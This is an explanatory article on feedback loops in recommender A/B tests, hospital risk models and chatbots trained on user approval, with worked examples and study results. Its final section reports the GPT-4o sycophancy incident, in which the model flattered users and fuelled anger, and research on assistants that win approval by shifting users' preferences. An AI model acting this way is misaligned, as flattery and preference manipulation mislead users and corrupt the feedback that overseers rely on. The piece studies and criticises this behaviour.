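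Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe tests from their work in industry. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in two rounds of testing but brought gains after each launch. Changes to ranking formulas also did better after launch than in their tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and pooled training data is only one of their explanations. Creators also redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was live, which a test on a small group would not have prompted them to do.

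### Three ways to redesign the test

Brennan, Cong and colleagues model the outcome for user *i* as

*Y*ᵢ = β(*a*) + δ(*a*)*M* + the sum, over users *j*, of *w*ᵢⱼ γ(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the recommender that serves user *i* and *b* the one that serves user *j*. The first term is how well *a* does on its own. The second is what it gains from having *M* items to choose from. In the third, *w*ᵢⱼ is how much user *j*'s clicks reveal about user *i*'s taste, and γ(*a*, *b*) is how much *a* benefits from data that *b* produced.

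Suppose that each recommender's data are equally useful to both. Then γ depends only on which recommender produced the data, and we can write γ₁ for the treatment and γ₀ for the control. With half of the users in each group, the pooled test is off by *W*(γ₀ − γ₁), where *W* is the average total weight of other users' clicks. If the treatment is the better explorer, γ₁ is larger than γ₀ and the test understates its value. The researchers examined three alternatives:

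- *Cluster randomisation* assigns whole groups of users with similar tastes, such as countries, to one recommender. Only clicks that carry information from one cluster to another still cause an error. If these make up a share *c* of the total weight, the error is *cW*(γ₀ − γ₁).
- *Data diversion* trains each recommender only on its own users' clicks. The error is ½*W*(γ₀ − γ₁), half as large as before. Some error remains because each recommender has half of the data that it would have after a full launch.
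- *User-corpus co-diversion* divides the items as well as the users, and each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. This adds ½*M*(δ₀ − δ₁) to the error of data diversion, because a recommender that makes good use of a large catalogue can't show it with a small one.

Under these assumptions, clustering beats data diversion whenever less than half of the useful information crosses cluster boundaries. However, clustering is less precise. The researchers roughly estimate that random error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so clusters of 100 users would make the error about ten times as large.

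Dividing the catalogue lets researchers measure how exploration changes the set of videos that find an audience, which the other designs can't do. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) devised the method at Google for this purpose and describe it in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. If both groups draw on one catalogue, a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group becomes popular in the other too. The researchers also matched each group's share of the videos to its share of the users, for instance by giving 5% of users 5% of the videos, because so few users exploring the entire catalogue would barely change it.

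Su and colleagues reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos in one group on a short-video platform with billions of users. Over three months, roughly 50% more videos in that group passed each of several popularity thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. They counted interactions only after a video had left the reserved slots, so the extra exposure didn't inflate the figures directly. They note that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no benefit, or even a loss.

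Brennan, Cong and colleagues also compared the designs in a simulation modelled on that of Chaney and colleagues. They tested pairs drawn from four recommenders: a random one, an ideal one given every user's tastes, and two that learn from similarities between items or between users. In the worst cases, the pooled test's estimate of how often users took up a recommender's suggestions was nearly ten times too high. The error usually shrank as a recommender's share of users grew, which fits the idea that the recommender had been benefiting from the other's exploration.

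When users' tastes fell into distinct groups, all three designs reduced the error. Co-diversion generally worked best and clustering worst, although distinct groups ought to suit clustering. But the ranking depended on which recommenders the test compared, and for one pair co-diversion became the most biased design when tastes were strongly grouped. Clustering didn't create new errors in the opposite direction, which a shortage of data or items can do.

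Their live evidence comes from a large global recommender. The treatment promoted recently published content in some countries, while the recommender in the control countries stayed the same. Users in the control countries still began to consume more recent content, and the increase was larger where they engaged with much the same content as users in treated countries. In treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference. Pooled training data would explain both findings, since the control recommender could learn from treated users which new items were worth showing. The researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous causal evidence. It indicates that the treatment affected the control countries, but does not establish how much this changed the test's result.

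### When the worse algorithm wins

A company can often tolerate an error in the measured difference between two recommenders if the test still picks the better one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when the test does so. They treat each recommender as a *bandit algorithm*, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. At each step two users arrive, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms learn from both results. They measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

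They find that the pooled test still picks the better algorithm when the other is worse because it explores too much, but picks the wrong one when the other is worse because it explores too little.

In their simulations, one option earns a click 80% of the time and the other 20%. A greedy algorithm running alone tries each option once, then always shows the one with the higher average. With probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, the good option fails on its first trial and the bad one succeeds. The good option's average is then 0 and the bad option's stays above 0, so the algorithm shows the bad option to every later user and loses an average of 0.6 clicks per user. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*.

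If the greedy algorithm shares data with one that keeps trying both options, the partner's successes with the good option soon raise that option's average, and the greedy algorithm switches to it. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard partners: ε-greedy, which occasionally picks an option at random, and UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives a bonus to options it has seldom tried. With either partner, the greedy algorithm's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The partner's regret keeps growing, at least as fast as log *T*, because it keeps trying the worse option. So the greedy algorithm wins the test, although on its own it would lose by a margin proportional to *T*.

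Sharing data doesn't help an algorithm that explores too much, because its losses come from the poor options it keeps trying. Li and colleagues consider versions of ε-greedy and UCB with a setting α, where a higher α means more exploration and regret grows like *T* to the power α. When two such algorithms share data, the one with the higher α still has the higher regret. In simulations, single tests of two UCB algorithms were more reliable when the algorithms pooled their data than when they ran separately. The researchers attribute this to both algorithms facing the same lucky and unlucky results when they share data.

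Before a test, a company may not know which kind of algorithm it has. Li and colleagues propose watching the average result across all users as the company gradually moves them to the apparent winner. If that average falls, the winner may have depended on the loser's exploration. In the video example, raising the greedy recommender's share from a half to three quarters would lower the overall click rate from 12.5% to about 11.3%.

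But the warning can come late. When the researchers simulated greedy against UCB, total regret rose sharply only once the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the users, because a little exploration helps a lot when there are only two options. Zheng and Zhao recommend including an even-split phase to better approximate the effect of a full launch. That would help a new recommender held back by a small share of users, but in this simulation the wrong algorithm was still ahead at an even split.

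The model also gives all users the same tastes. With more personalised recommenders, one user's clicks have less effect on another user's recommendations, so the bias should shrink. Li and colleagues conjecture that no test design can pick the right winner for every pair of algorithms.

### When every click has a known origin

The company runs both recommenders, so it can record which one produced each click. It knows more about the source of its clicks than a store knows about visits that began in someone else's chat window, but this doesn't remove the bias. The obvious rule of discarding the other recommender's clicks amounts to data diversion.

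Discarding the clicks that came from the other recommender is expensive. Li and colleagues point out that a company would have to keep separate counts of likes and train separate neural networks for each of the many tests it runs at once, and Zheng and Zhao say the cost can be prohibitive. Discarding the clicks also wastes useful data, because the two recommenders often make the same choice, and a click on that shared choice is organic with respect to the choice of recommender.

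*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes *weighted training* as a way to keep such clicks. A separate model predicts the probability *g* that a data point came from the treatment group, using its features but not its label. If a share *p* of users is in that group, the data point gets a weight of *g*/*p* when training the treatment recommender and (1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*) when training the control recommender.

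Suppose each recommender makes 100 recommendations. The treatment shows 60 long videos and 40 short ones, and the control shows 40 long and 60 short. A long video then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment, so all 100 long videos get a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in the treatment's training, and all 100 short ones get 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted totals are 120 and 80, which match the treatment's own 60:40 mix. Data diversion produces the same mix by giving the treatment's own recommendations a weight of 2 and the rest 0, but it uses only 100 data points instead of 200. Si proves that, of all weights that reproduce the right mix, the ones based on these probabilities have the smallest average square, which should keep random error low.

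The proof assumes that users respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever system made it, though Si describes an adjustment for cases where they don't. In the earlier example, a new video that only the explorer had shown would get a weight of zero in the greedy recommender's training, so the greedy recommender would no longer learn from the explorer's discoveries. But weights can't create clicks on videos that nobody has tried, so the explorer would still have only half of its discoveries.

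Si simulated a platform that ranks long and short videos by a formula, and tested a small change to the formula on 1.28 million users, 100 times. The table gives the average error in the estimated change in the share of short videos, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the 100 tests in brackets. The last column comes from tests of two identical recommenders, where a standard significance test should find a difference only 5% of the time.

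| Training during the test | Half of users in treatment | A fifth of users in treatment | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | +1.8 (0.2) | +1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted | +0.2 (0.4) | +0.2 (0.4) | 45% |
| None | +1.1 (0.1) | +1.3 (0.1) | 6% |

When users are split evenly, separate training nearly removes the average error but makes any single test unreliable. When only a fifth of users are in the treatment, which is closer to how companies begin a test, separate training is as far off as pooling, but in the opposite direction. Weighting does much better on both counts, even though the model that predicts where each data point came from was only slightly better than guessing. The two formulas produce similar recommendations, so most weights should be close to 1 anyway.

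The false alarms are a serious drawback of both remedies. Everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model, so a chance difference in its training data affects them all together, but the standard test treats users as independent. For the other two outcomes Si measured, the false-alarm rate was 9–11% with weighting and 60–65% with separate training. Si concludes that both remedies need new ways of calculating uncertainty. Weighting still requires the company to train two recommenders, plus the model that supplies the weights.

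A more direct approach is to check what the other recommender would have done. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) does this for online advertising, where a model picks an advert and bids for the space to show it. It replays each request from the current model's log through the new model, and trains the new model on that entry only if the two models' choices are close enough. The company can do this because it has both models and can rerun them.

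In their simulation, the researchers compared each version of the new model with one trained as though it had served everyone. By their measure, the difference between the two models' choices was 6.61 with pooling and 0.80 with separate training. It fell to 0.51 when they kept only the entries where both models would have picked the same advert, but this retained only 22% of the current model's log. Filtering on bids alone gave 6.82, no better than pooling.

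Oh and colleagues then ran a live test, which they say was the first for a remedy of this kind in advertising auctions. They compared average costs per click for one advertiser over three days. The average was 19.58 in local currency for the reference model, which was trained only on its own data while it served everyone. It was 9.73 for the pooled version, 10.74 for the separate version and 20.02 for the version with the bid filter. The bid filter came closest to the reference, although it had failed in the simulation, and the researchers didn't try the simulation's best filter live. They conclude that the best filter depends on the setting. Chance could also explain the result, since there was so little data that the 95% interval for the reference model alone runs from 13.33 to 32.16.

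## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they learn from

A hospital can't rerun a patient's care the way an advertising company can replay an old request through a new model. If a model warns that a patient may die and clinicians step in, nobody finds out what would have happened without the warning.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same warning signs, such as low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, and 40 of them would die under usual care. A risk model flags all 100. Clinicians treat them early and save 35 of the 40, so the record shows 5 deaths. If patients without the signs also die 5% of the time, a second model trained on this record will assign the signs no added risk. If the hospital then replaces the first model with the second, the alerts stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients may die.

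The alert induced 35 of the 95 survivals. The other 60 are organic with respect to it, but all 95 look the same in the record.

### A simulation on real records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in 2023. The patients, test results and original outcomes were real, but the researchers simulated the alerts, the clinicians' responses and the benefits of treatment. They chose how often an alert would prevent the predicted outcome, then changed that share of the recorded outcomes.

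They called this share the *effective intervention rate*, and tried values from 5% to 75% of correct alerts, with 0% as the baseline. They simulated three situations:

- Retraining a model after use. They split the Boston records into ten periods. A model trained on one period raised alerts about likely deaths in the next, the researchers changed some deaths to survivals, and the model then retrained on the result.
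- Adding a second model after the first. A model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, ran first in the New York data. Preventing an injury also prevented any death that had followed within 72 hours. Of 1,074 deaths in the data for a new mortality model, this removed 18 at the 5% rate and 185 at the 50% rate.
- Running two models at once. The kidney and mortality models made predictions about the same patients. When clinicians acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the simulation counted the other prediction as out of date.

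In the first two situations, the researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. In the third, they measured *effective accuracy*, the share of all predictions that were both correct and still up to date.

| Situation | Assumed response | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, first round | 5% of flagged deaths prevented | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
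| Retraining, average of all rounds | 5% prevented | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Retraining, average of all rounds | 50% prevented | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Second model after the first | 5% of flagged kidney injuries prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Second model after the first | 50% prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Two at once, kidney model | Clinicians act on 75% of alerts | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
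| Two at once, mortality model | Clinicians act on 75% of alerts | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the first row, false alarms rise from 56 to 73 for every 100 survivors. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the published version's ranges as relative losses: 9–39% of specificity after one retraining, 8–15% for the second model, and 1–28% of effective accuracy for two models used at once.

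Preventing one flagged death in twenty does a surprising amount of damage. If treatment saves flagged patients at random, it lowers all the high risks by about the same proportion and should barely change how patients rank. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers also simulated neglect, by turning 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly left unflagged into deaths. In an invented group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, a model with the first row's baseline would lead clinicians to save about four or five patients and neglect about four. Those four deaths are among patients who looked safe, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the size of the loss at the 5% rate probably depends on the neglect assumption.

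The third situation also depends on a strong assumption, because a treatment can change a patient's condition without making another prediction wrong. Effective accuracy hardly changed when clinicians acted on only 10% of alerts.

### Evidence from hospitals that use such models

The best direct check comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used the CHARTwatch model since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act.

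An effective intervention rate of about 10% best matched what the researchers observed. They modelled the effect of retraining at this and other rates, measuring accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Each retraining lowered CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, though the losses add up over time. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the Boston model's AUC fell by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74, after one retraining at half that intervention rate.

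The Toronto result is reassuring for a single update, but the retraining was simulated, and only the alerts and responses came from live use. The intervention rate is also uncertain, because a chart can't show whether a patient would have got worse without the alert. Clinicians who already expected trouble might have given the same treatment anyway.

Some alerts barely affect the recorded outcomes, so a high rate of alerts doesn't imply a high rate of induced outcomes. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) describes a trial with 180 patients whom a model had flagged as high-risk. A random group got an early assessment by a kidney specialist, while the others saw one only if their own doctors asked. According to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, 42% of the first group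 and 36% of the second developed a kidney injury, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clinicians followed few of the specialists' recommendations. A trial this small can't rule out a modest effect.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

*Performative prediction* is the general term for prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea from social theory into machine learning in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. A warning that a patient will soon return to hospital can be self-negating, because it can prompt extra care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction of death can be self-fulfilling if it leads clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment.

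A harmful model can look right when its predictions are self-fulfilling, just as a good model looks wrong when its predictions are self-negating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a harmful model can look right, using a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life because of the side effects. The centre builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients with slow-growing tumours, who gain least.

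Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. Patients with slow tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without treatment. Those with fast tumours have a 40% chance with treatment and a 20% chance without. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the centre stops treating patients with fast tumours, 20 more of every 100 of them die, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The extra deaths are induced signals, and retraining the model on them would only strengthen the rule that caused them.

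Conversely, if a hospital begins treating high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated, and the treatment works, the AUC falls because fewer of them die. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then withdraw it. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing whom the hospital treated before and whether the model leads it to treat high-risk or low-risk patients.

A risk model is *calibrated* if, at every level of predicted risk, that share of patients has the outcome, such as 30% of those given a 30% risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on both the old records and those made after its introduction, it has had no effect on outcomes. Either treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference. The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature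 and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. This case is enough to show that accuracy after deployment is not a reliable test of benefit.

### When a log reveals the effect of a prediction

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when ordinary records are enough to separate a prediction's effect from the risk that was already there. Let *X* be a patient's features, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Y* the outcome. The quantity they want is

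*M*(*x*, *ŷ*) = the average of *Y* for patients with *X* = *x* under do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*),

or what would happen to this kind of patient if the hospital issued that prediction.

The hospital's log must include the predictions, because a model trained on the old data without them makes extra errors once the hospital changes its predictions. If the outcome shifts by α for each unit of the prediction, the extra error is proportional to α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions.

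But recording predictions is usually not enough, because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. In the opening example, every patient with the warning signs got an alert. The 5% death rate could mean that the signs are dangerous and the alerts save lives, or that the signs are harmless and the alerts do nothing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such a log can't identify the effect of predictions without further assumptions, and describe three situations in which it can.

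In the first, the predictions include random noise. Two patients have identical records, but the noise gives one a risk of 28% and the other 32%, and only the second triggers an alert. Over many such pairs, the difference in outcomes is the effect of the alert. As with inverse weighting, the log can't be used to estimate the effect of predictions the old model had no chance of making. A little noise was enough in the experiments, but noise within narrow limits supports conclusions only about models similar to the old one.

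In the second, the model's scores follow a more complicated pattern than the illness does. Suppose that patients with severity 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 1, 4 and 9, and stay in hospital for 2.5, 6 and 10.5 days. If severity alone would lengthen the stay by equal steps, it can't explain why the stay rises by 3.5 days in the first step and 4.5 in the second. The scores rise by 3 points and then 5, so the extra day comes from the extra 2 points. Each point therefore adds half a day, perhaps because clinicians keep high-scoring patients in for observation. If the scores had been 1, 2 and 3, no one could have separated the two effects. The method works only if the two effects add together and the illness does follow the simpler pattern. If severity itself had a curved effect, the calculation would wrongly attribute some of that effect to the score.

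The third situation arises when the prediction takes only a few values, such as alert or no alert, while the underlying risk varies smoothly. Suppose the hospital sends an alert when a patient's risk of death reaches 30%. Patients just below the cutoff die at a rate of 29%, and those just above it at a rate of 22%. Their conditions are nearly the same, so the alert probably prevents 7 or 8 deaths per 100 patients near the cutoff. To extend this figure to patients with a 70% risk, the analyst has to assume that the alert has the same effect on them, but the sickest patients may respond quite differently.

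The researchers tested this on US census records with simulated effects of predictions. When any of the three conditions held, a model given the recorded prediction as an input could forecast outcomes under new predictions about as well as one trained on data from the new setting. When none held, its forecasts were worse than without that input.

Hospitals can break two further assumptions. The analysis assumes that predictions don't change patients' features, but early treatment changes the blood test results that the model uses the next day. It also assumes that one patient's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome, but an alert that brings a nurse to one patient may take her away from another. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, calls identifiability an important obstacle to learning these effects from observational data.

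### Recording treatment and estimating the missing deaths

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which predictions clinicians act on. This record makes other corrections possible, but the obvious ways to use it also have problems.

One remedy is to drop affected patients before retraining. Colacci and colleagues tried removing everyone who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that it may help. In the opening example, though, this would remove all 95 survivors and leave only the 5 patients who died, so the signs would look invariably fatal. The AUC could miss this error because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, not whether its stated risks are right. Removing all 100 flagged patients avoids that distortion but leaves no data for learning about the signs. Vaid and colleagues simulated removing patients only in proportion to the intervention rate, which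 recovered part of the lost performance.

Another approach is to tell the model which patients received treatment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain why this can backfire. Clinicians treat the sickest patients, so a model that isn't designed to estimate causes may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk and predict even more deaths among the people whom treatment saved. The treatment data helps only if the model also accounts for every reason some patients were treated and others weren't.

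Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes would have occurred without the model. They multiply the effect of treatment by the share of patients who get it, before and after the model's introduction, and take the difference. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, and the share of patients who get it rises from 10% to 25%. The model has then changed the death rate by

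(−0.20 × 0.25) − (−0.20 × 0.10) = −0.03,

or 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. If 20 of every 100 patients get an alert and 4 of those die, the alerts look right only 20% of the time. Adding back the 3 prevented deaths raises this to 7 out of 20, or 35%.

In simulations, the share of patients getting treatment rose by 16 percentage points while the model's true accuracy stayed constant. Without correction, the measured share of alerts that proved right was about 65% too low, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. The simulations supplied good information about the effect of treatment, but a hospital has to estimate that effect from patients whom doctors chose to treat, so confounding can distort the estimate. The method also assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts.

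### Withholding alerts from a random group

A hospital could avoid much of this guesswork with a *hold-out set*, a random group of patients for whom the model produces no risk score. Their outcomes are organic with respect to the model's predictions about them, so developers can safely retrain the model on those outcomes.

The objection to withholding alerts is that some patients may die without them. If alerts prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients, a hospital that withheld them from 5% of its 10,000 annual patients would expect 15 additional deaths a year. Ansari and colleagues note that the concern grows as clinicians build a model into their routine and its use becomes the standard of care.

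*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) replies that there is often no viable alternative to a hold-out set, and that without one, updates would eventually give everyone worse risk scores. Flagged patients who happened to go untreated are not a substitute, even if the hospital records every treatment, because clinicians may have left them untreated for looking healthier or for being too ill to benefit. The paper concedes that where it is intolerable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital must accept a less accurate model. It finds hold-out sets easier to defend where the harm to each person is small.

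Another reply is that hospitals often don't know whether their alerts help. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that many AI early warning systems have no effect on mortality, and that only a handful of trials have tested such systems by randomising groups of patients or clinicians. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such a trial, giving only some clinicians access to the model. The other clinicians' patients can then also serve as a hold-out set. This argument for withholding alerts is strong until someone shows that they help, and weaker afterwards. If alerts have no effect, withholding them is harmless, but there is also no bias to correct. The more deaths they prevent, the more the hospital needs clean data, and the more deaths it risks by withholding alerts to collect it.

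*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines hold-out sets under four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating them justly. Choosing the hold-out patients by lottery helps with justice because it spreads the risk evenly among current patients. But most of the benefit of a better model goes to future patients, so those in the hold-out set bear a risk for other people's sake, which makes it hard to justify enrolling them without their consent.

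A hospital could reduce the risk to patients by randomising alerts only for those close to the cutoff, where clinicians have the least reason to prefer sending an alert or withholding it. This would measure the alert's effect on borderline cases but show little about its effect on the sickest patients, for whom withholding an alert is hardest to defend and whose records the model may have changed the most.

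## User approval and opinions that a chatbot has shaped

A chatbot that learns from its users' approval has a less dependable signal than hospital records, which measure things that matter, such as whether a patient lived. The chatbot can win approval without helping anyone. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It started to reverse the update on 28 April because the new version was too flattering and agreeable, a fault known as *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

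### What the thumbs-up data did

OpenAI refines its models by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes involving the model's memory of its users. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably amplified the problem, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

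This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's accounts don't establish it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It was more cautious in the second account, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy goes away. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the combination may have caused the problem.

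The accounts are clearer about why testing missed the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The company was therefore checking the model with much the same kind of signal it had used in training. If flattery wins approval, it raises the score in both training and testing. Assigning users at random doesn't help, because the test may correctly show that the update increases approval, but more approval doesn't necessarily mean more benefit.

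OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and deciding that bad behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

### Winning approval and changing what people want

A user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot praises the plan and gets a thumbs-up that honest criticism would not have received. The flattery induced the rating, but it didn't change the user's goal of having a business that makes money, so his approval is a poor measure of whether the answer served him.

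After a year of such conversations, the same user may no longer want criticism. If he is offered a blunt assistant and a flattering one, he knowingly picks the flattering one. His choice now reflects his preference accurately, but the chatbot induced that preference. A later system that learns from his ratings and choices inherits both problems, and it may have no record of the conversations that caused them.

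Better measurement can help with the first problem. Asking the user about the advice again once the business has opened would probably get a more useful answer than a thumbs-up on the day. But better measurement doesn't solve the second problem and could make it worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that it is easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, would discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could reward a chatbot for using flattery to change what they want.

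### Predicting a change in preferences before it happens

One response is to estimate how a system will change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed a way to do this for recommenders. They describe a user's preferences by a list of numbers *u* and each item by a list *x* of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, written *x*·*u*, gives the item's value to that user, which they call engagement. The method has four steps:

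1. Learn how preferences move. A neural network trains on logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. Nobody can observe the preferences themselves, so the network guesses them, and a fixed rule converts each guess into a probability for every item on offer. Training adjusts the guesses until they predict the users' actual choices well.
2. Simulate the new recommender. The network takes a user's history, the new recommender offers a list, and the simulation picks an item. That choice joins the history and the cycle repeats.
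3. Compare the result with a baseline that the designers take to be safe. The researchers use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chose at random.
4. Penalise the difference. The gap from a baseline is the engagement of the chosen items under the user's new preferences, minus the engagement of the same items under the baseline preferences.

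With equal weights, subtracting a third of each gap from current engagement gives a third of

*x*·*u*(now) + *x*·*u*(initial) + *x*·*u*(random),

so the new recommender trains to maximise this sum. In an invented case, recommender A turns a lover of cookery videos into a follower of political rows. Each political video is worth 8 to her now, but 0 by her initial preferences and 1 by those she would have developed with random recommendations, a total of 9. Recommender B keeps offering cookery, which scores 5, 5 and 4, a total of 14. Engagement alone favours A, while the sum favours B.

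The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them towards those tastes. The table compares recommenders that plan only one step ahead with ones that plan for the long term. The researchers trained all four recommenders directly on the simulated users, without relying on the network's predictions.

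| Recommender | Engagement now | By initial preferences | By random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by drawing users towards a single taste. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

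A recommender trained to maximise the sum should score well on it, so a harder test is whether the method works when it has to learn users' behaviour from logs. Recommenders trained on the network's simulated users and tested on the "real" ones scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network had predicted 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but gave the one that manipulated people more than twice its actual score. A company could use such estimates to choose between recommenders, but releasing any recommender whose estimate passed a fixed threshold would be risky.

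### Choosing a baseline for preferences

As with a purchase, whether a preference counts as induced depends on the alternative it is compared with. Using a person's initial preferences as the baseline makes every change suspect, including a new interest in the piano or a recovery from self-hatred. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people the same.

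Following a user's initial preferences can also lock in earlier influence. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. A system that follows his initial preferences never shows him conspiracy theories if he starts out disliking them, but shows him nothing else if he already believes them when it first measures his preferences. A previous recommender may well have made him a believer, and the new system would then treat the preferences that recommender shaped as what Bob really wants.

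Random recommendations allow people to change, but they still influence them, because they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If two thirds of a site's videos are about politics, a random recommender will show mostly politics. The researchers would prefer to know how users would develop if they could see and absorb everything available, but no such users exist, so they use random lists instead. A chatbot's developer can't use this substitute, because nobody would keep talking to a chatbot that gave random answers. The developer might compare the chatbot with an earlier version or with no chatbot at all, and could get a different estimate of the induced change from each comparison.

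Even a perfect estimate of the change wouldn't determine whether it was bad. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can alter people's preferences. Each one either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that it left the system unable to act in many settings. Preference scores alone may not be enough to choose among these definitions. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory lowers his score by 100 points according to his current preferences, and each later one is worth 100 to him. If the conspiracy theories were instead difficult music that Bob learns to love, the numbers would be the same, but many people would welcome the influence.

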